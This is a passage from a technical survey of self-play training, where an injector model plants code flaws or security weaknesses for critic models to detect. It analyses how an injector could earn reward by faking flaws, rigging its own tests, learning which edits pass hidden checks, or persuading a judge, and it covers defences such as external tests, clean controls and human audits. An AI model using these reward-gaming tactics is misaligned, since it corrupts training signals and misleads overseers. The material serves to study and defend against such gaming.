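| Pahwa and colleagues | 0 | Near 0 if the critics are confident | Up to 1 |
| Wei and colleagues (repair) | −1 | −0.8 if every attempt succeeds, 1 − 1.8*s* if only some do | −0.8 |
| *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (repair) | −1 | −0.2 if every attempt succeeds, +1 if only some do | −0.2 |

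### What a rejected edit should cost

In the earlier inequality, *c* measures how much worse a rejected edit is for the injector than a caught one, relative to what it gains from a miss. The rewards used by Juneja and colleagues give *c* = 1, while those used by Chen and colleagues and by Pahwa and colleagues give *c* = 0. With the earlier values (*f* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.02), faking earns the injector more than planting a genuine flaw if the check accepts more than about 54% of fakes when *c* = 1, or more than about 2% when *c* = 0. Chen and colleagues could raise their threshold to 54% without extra computation by changing the reward for a caught flaw from −1 to 0.

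A penalty can't make up for a check that rejects too many genuine flaws. If the check accepts a share *r* of them, faking pays when

*a* > *r*(*g* + *c*)/(*f* + *c*)

As *c* grows, the right-hand side approaches *r* but never exceeds it. So if an injector finds a kind of fake that the check accepts more often than it accepts genuine flaws, it will prefer that fake however large the penalty is.

A large penalty for rejected flaws also discourages subtle ones. Suppose the check accepts 90% of obvious flaws and 30% of subtle ones, and the critic misses 2% of the accepted obvious flaws and half of the accepted subtle ones. Without a penalty, a subtle flaw earns 0.15 on average and an obvious one earns 0.018. With a penalty of 1, the subtle flaw loses 0.55 on average and the obvious one loses 0.08. The injector switches to obvious flaws once the penalty passes 0.22, so a designer who wants subtle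 flaws needs a check that recognizes them.

In the repair games, the injector gets no positive reward for a bug that no attempt repairs, so it gains nothing by pairing a harmless edit with a test that always fails. Copying this rule in a critic game would help less. If the critic made eight independent attempts and the injector won only when they disagreed, the injector would still win 57% of the time with an accepted fake, because even a good critic sometimes flags sound work, and 15% of the time with a genuine flaw.

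### Tests the injector cannot write

An injector that writes its own test script can rig it, so most of these systems get their tests from another source. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* and the system of Liang and colleagues, the tests come with the task. Pahwa and colleagues built their tests before training began. They point out that an injector supplying both the edit and the test would "control its own ground truth", and that its easiest strategy would be to write a weak test that always reports a flaw.

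The researchers' tests are programs that attack a running copy of the application, each aimed at one known class of weakness. They first weakened chosen places in the code and ran the matching attack, keeping a place only if the attack worked on the weakened version and failed on the original. For one group of weaknesses, a model proposed 206 places and 78 passed.

In each round of training, the injector receives one of these places and a change that completes an ordinary development task. It edits the change to hide a weakness in it. The system then checks that the edit applies, the application builds, the existing tests pass, the task is still complete and the attack works. An edit that fails any of these checks earns no reward. Before self-play, 58% of the injector's edits passed all five, and the rate rose to 70% after the researchers retrained it on its own successful edits.

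A successful attack is a concrete input that makes the edited program do something wrong, and anyone can rerun it. The attack also records the path from where the input enters the program to the line that misuses it. When the critic searches a whole repository, the reward formula uses this path to grade where the critic located the weakness. A critic that reaches the right verdict with an invented explanation then gets a lower reward than one with a correct explanation.

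Pahwa and colleagues measured what they would have lost by using a program that reads the code without running it. They compared its verdicts with the results of the attacks on 600 edits:

| | Attack works | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code reader reports a weakness | 390 | 35 |
| Code reader reports none | 19 | 156 |

It would have accepted 18.3% of the edits that the attacks could not exploit. But these fakes would have earned an average reward of only 0.21, compared with 0.34 for the confirmed weaknesses, because they fooled the critics less. This is probably because the fakes contained patterns that critics look for, such as unfiltered input near a database query. This is an exception to the assumption that a good critic passes most fakes. It may not last, because a critic that learned to recognize when such a pattern is harmless would pass more of them. The injector also had no reason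 to look for better fakes, since it was never rewarded for one.

The method takes a lot of time and computing to set up and run. The researchers found 60 usable places in one application and 186 across seven. Training the simpler of their two critics takes about eight hours on a machine with four GPUs, and most of that time goes to running the applications. Each attack also confirms only the class of weakness it targets, so the injector can learn new ways to hide known kinds of weakness but earns no reward for planting a new kind.

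### Repeated runs

Running each test several times removes most unstable tests and makes rare flaws easier to detect, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs. In the earlier example of a helper function that skips a number in one call out of a hundred, 60 runs would expose the flaw only 45% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time would take about 300 runs.

Repetition is most informative when the original and edited versions face the same conditions. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different purpose. One model writes two-player games for another to train on, and the researchers check each game by running pairs of versions from the same random seed with the same moves. Any difference in the result must then come from the code. An injector could still derive random numbers from the text of the code, so repeated runs work best with tests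 the injector can't write.

### A second implementation for ambiguous tasks

A concrete input settles a dispute only if people agree on the right output. People agree that the averaging function should return 4 for the list 2, 4, 6, but not on what it should return for an empty list.

Li and colleagues use a method that could detect such cases. A second model, from a different family, writes its own version of each game from the same description without seeing the first. The researchers replay both versions from 60 shared seeds and reject the game if any result differs. This test rejected one of the 42 games for which they kept a record. One version of that game allowed 30 actions and the other 31, a difference the researchers traced to an ambiguity in the description.

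In an injector game, a second model could write its own averaging function from the one-sentence task. If its function and the original gave different results for an empty list, the check would not accept that input as proof of a flaw. The second function depends only on the task, so the check could reuse it for every edit. On hard tasks, however, the second function would contain its own mistakes, which would cause the check to reject some genuine flaws.

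Two versions can also share a misreading, or differ too rarely for the replays to catch the difference. Li and colleagues compared ten accepted games by hand with their descriptions and found that eight matched exactly. One of the other two rounded a score that the description left unrounded, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. At that rate, 60 replays would reveal the difference only about 3.5% of the time.

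### Hidden tests

An injector that can read the tests can look for a harmless edit that the tests wrongly fail. Hiding the tests makes this harder, and so does hiding the reasons for a rejection. Rajan's model, for example, got more incorrect repairs past the tests once it saw why its first attempts had failed. Pahwa and colleagues hide both the check results and the critic's verdict from their injector.

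Even when the tests are hidden from the injector, the reward shows whether each edit passed the check, so over thousands of edits the injector can learn which kinds of edits pass. Regularly replacing some of the tests would slow this down, but someone has to write the new ones and confirm that they pass on the original code. If the tests are also hidden from the solver, a bug may be impossible to repair when a hidden test is its only description.

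### Clean controls from the same injector

With ordinary clean controls, a critic can still recognize the injector's style. Pahwa and colleagues prevent this by having the injector write the controls too. In 30% of rounds, it has to make an edit of similar size that adds no weakness. A simple classifier given only the size of each edit and the number of separate changes was right 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

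The researchers also remove clues from the critics' instructions that could reveal whether an edit is flawed. The critic that reviews a single edit receives identical instructions for flawed and clean edits. The critic that searches a repository always receives a report of a suspected weakness. On clean edits, the report describes a weakness that the injector did not add.

If 30% of a critic's inputs were clean controls and all verdicts had equal weight, the critic would score better by flagging sound work once more than 43% of accepted flaws were fake. Pahwa and colleagues give more weight to verdicts on clean edits, so that clean edits and edits accepted as flawed count equally overall. This protects the critic from that incentive as well as making half of its inputs clean would.

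Clean controls can also be mislabeled. The injector earns a reward when the critics flag its clean edits, which encourages it to write harmless code that looks suspicious. But an edit only has to survive the attacks to be labeled clean. If the injector added a real weakness that no attack tested for, a critic that found it would lose reward and the injector would gain it. Pahwa and colleagues do not report this happening. A designer could reduce the risk by running the attacks for every class of weakness on each clean edit, or by using some controls that the injector has never touched.

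### Letting the critic contest a flaw

In most critic games, the check's decision is final. If the check accepts a fake flaw, a critic that correctly finds nothing wrong has no way to object.

Two training methods let a model keep its answer when a critic challenges it. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) pairs a solver with two critics. A helpful critic points out errors in wrong solutions, and a misleading one invents errors in correct solutions and earns a reward if the solver abandons the right answer. In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026), a model can keep or revise its answer after a challenge. The method rewards both the model and the challenger based on whether the answer is correct, and it penalizes the challenger for unnecessary challenges.

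An injector game could use a similar rule. After passing an edit that the check accepted, the critic would receive the injector's explanation and either concede or contest the flaw. A slower and more reliable judge, such as a person, would settle each contest. If the critic gained a point for each contest it won and lost a point for each it lost, its best strategy would be to contest only flaws that it estimated were more likely fake than real.

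This would protect the critic from some false labels and reduce the reward for faking. But both existing methods decide who is right by comparing against a known answer. Where there is no known answer, the result depends on the judge, and a model trained to win contests might learn to persuade the judge instead of being right. Requiring the injector to supply an input that triggers the flaw would make the result depend less on persuasion.

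### Auditing the flaws the critic missed

People have too little time to read every edit, but they can read the ones where fakes are most common. In the earlier example of 1,000 edits, the stronger critic missed 27 of the 910 accepted flaws, and those 27 included nine of the ten fakes. Reading them at five minutes each would take just over two hours, compared with about 76 hours for all 910.

Reviewing only the edits that get past both the solver and the new critic would also save a lot of time in Chen and colleagues' game, where only about 200 of 6,000 would do so. A person could review those in 17 hours, while reviewing all 6,000 would take 500. The reviewer could correct the labels before the critic trained on them and replace the injector's reward for each fake with a penalty.

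This kind of audit becomes less effective once the critic has learned to flag sound work, because it will then "catch" more of the fakes. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the caught flaws and watch for a rise in false alarms on clean controls. They also need to see what the injector changed and its explanation of why the change is a flaw, since people often miss planted bugs without that information.

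### Testing the check with known defects

A check may reject almost nothing because the work is good or because the check cannot detect bad work. Four of the seven tests that Li and colleagues used had never rejected a game, so they planted defects in three games known to work and ran the tests on the original and defective versions. The originals passed, and the tests together caught all 30 defective versions.

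Some defects showed up in only one test. When the researchers reversed the code that decided the winner, the game still ended properly with one win and one loss, so only the comparison with the second implementation revealed the mistake. Only the test for hidden information detected versions that leaked an opponent's private information. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave the same results.

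The researchers chose the 12 defects, each of which was applied to up to three games to produce the 30 versions. The model that wrote the games received no reward for getting bad ones accepted. The result therefore shows that the unused tests worked, but not that they would withstand an injector searching for gaps.

Designers of an injector game could test the check by planting known fakes, such as renamed variables, equivalent mutants and true statements in place of reference steps. The number they need depends on the rewards. With the usual values and no penalty, the check would have to reject about 134 fakes of one kind in a row to give 95% confidence that faking that way doesn't benefit the injector. With a penalty of 1, four would be enough. Designers should also plant known genuine flaws, because a check that rejected everything would also reject every fake.

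Reading the check's code can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. *Reasoning Core* (2026) audits the 105 puzzle generators in Reasoning Gym, a collection used for training. One generator checks syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises, but omits a rule of logic. As described, it would accept "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs". If an injector turned a valid argument into this one, the check would reject a genuine flaw. Another program generates problems for the board game Go. It adds a stone after choosing the winning move, then checks that the move is still legal but not that it still captures anything.

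### Adding a third model to score the edits

Some qualities, such as whether a problem is clear or a bug is realistic, have no simple test. Bailey and colleagues use a model, which they call the guide, to score each theorem on such qualities. They multiply this score by the reward for difficulty, so a theorem of ideal difficulty earns almost nothing if the guide gives it a low score for being convoluted. If they added the two instead, a high reward for difficulty could make up for poor quality.

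The guide needed a lot of human work. The researchers did a long trial run, read the theorems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found. The guide also gave its score in the wrong format almost half the time until they trained it on 2,048 examples.

The guide's average score was high throughout the main run, but that could mean the writer had learned to get high scores without writing better statements. The researchers' separate count of long "or" statements is better evidence, because these stayed about as common as they were among the target theorems. The guide did not train during the run, so any weakness the writer found in it would have remained until someone noticed. An injector game that used such a guide would need similar independent measurements, and the guide's score could not replace a check that the flaw was real.

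### Collecting bugs made by accident

*BugPilot* removes the incentive to deceive by using bugs that a coding agent introduces accidentally while adding features. The agent received no training and no reward for fooling anyone. The researchers kept a result as a bug if an existing test failed, and otherwise had the agent continue changing the code.

These accidental bugs were harder for strong models to repair than bugs the same agent planted on request. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41% of the accidental bugs and 55% of the planted ones, and GPT-5 repaired 53% and 68%. GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs. The accidental bugs also involved much larger changes, across an average of 4.2 files instead of 1.3, so their difficulty may come partly from their size. They were more varied in type than the planted bugs and closer to the bugs found in real projects. The *BugPilot* conference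 abstract reports that training on them gave results over 4% better than training on bugs from two existing collections.

False accepts remain possible. A new feature may reasonably change something that an old test requires, so the test fails because it is out of date, even though the code is correct. Without a reward for fakes, such cases should stay about as common as they are in the agent's ordinary work.

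The drawback of using bugs that an agent makes by accident is that they don't adapt to the critic. The agent has no incentive to make bugs the critic misses, whereas an injector gets better at planting them.
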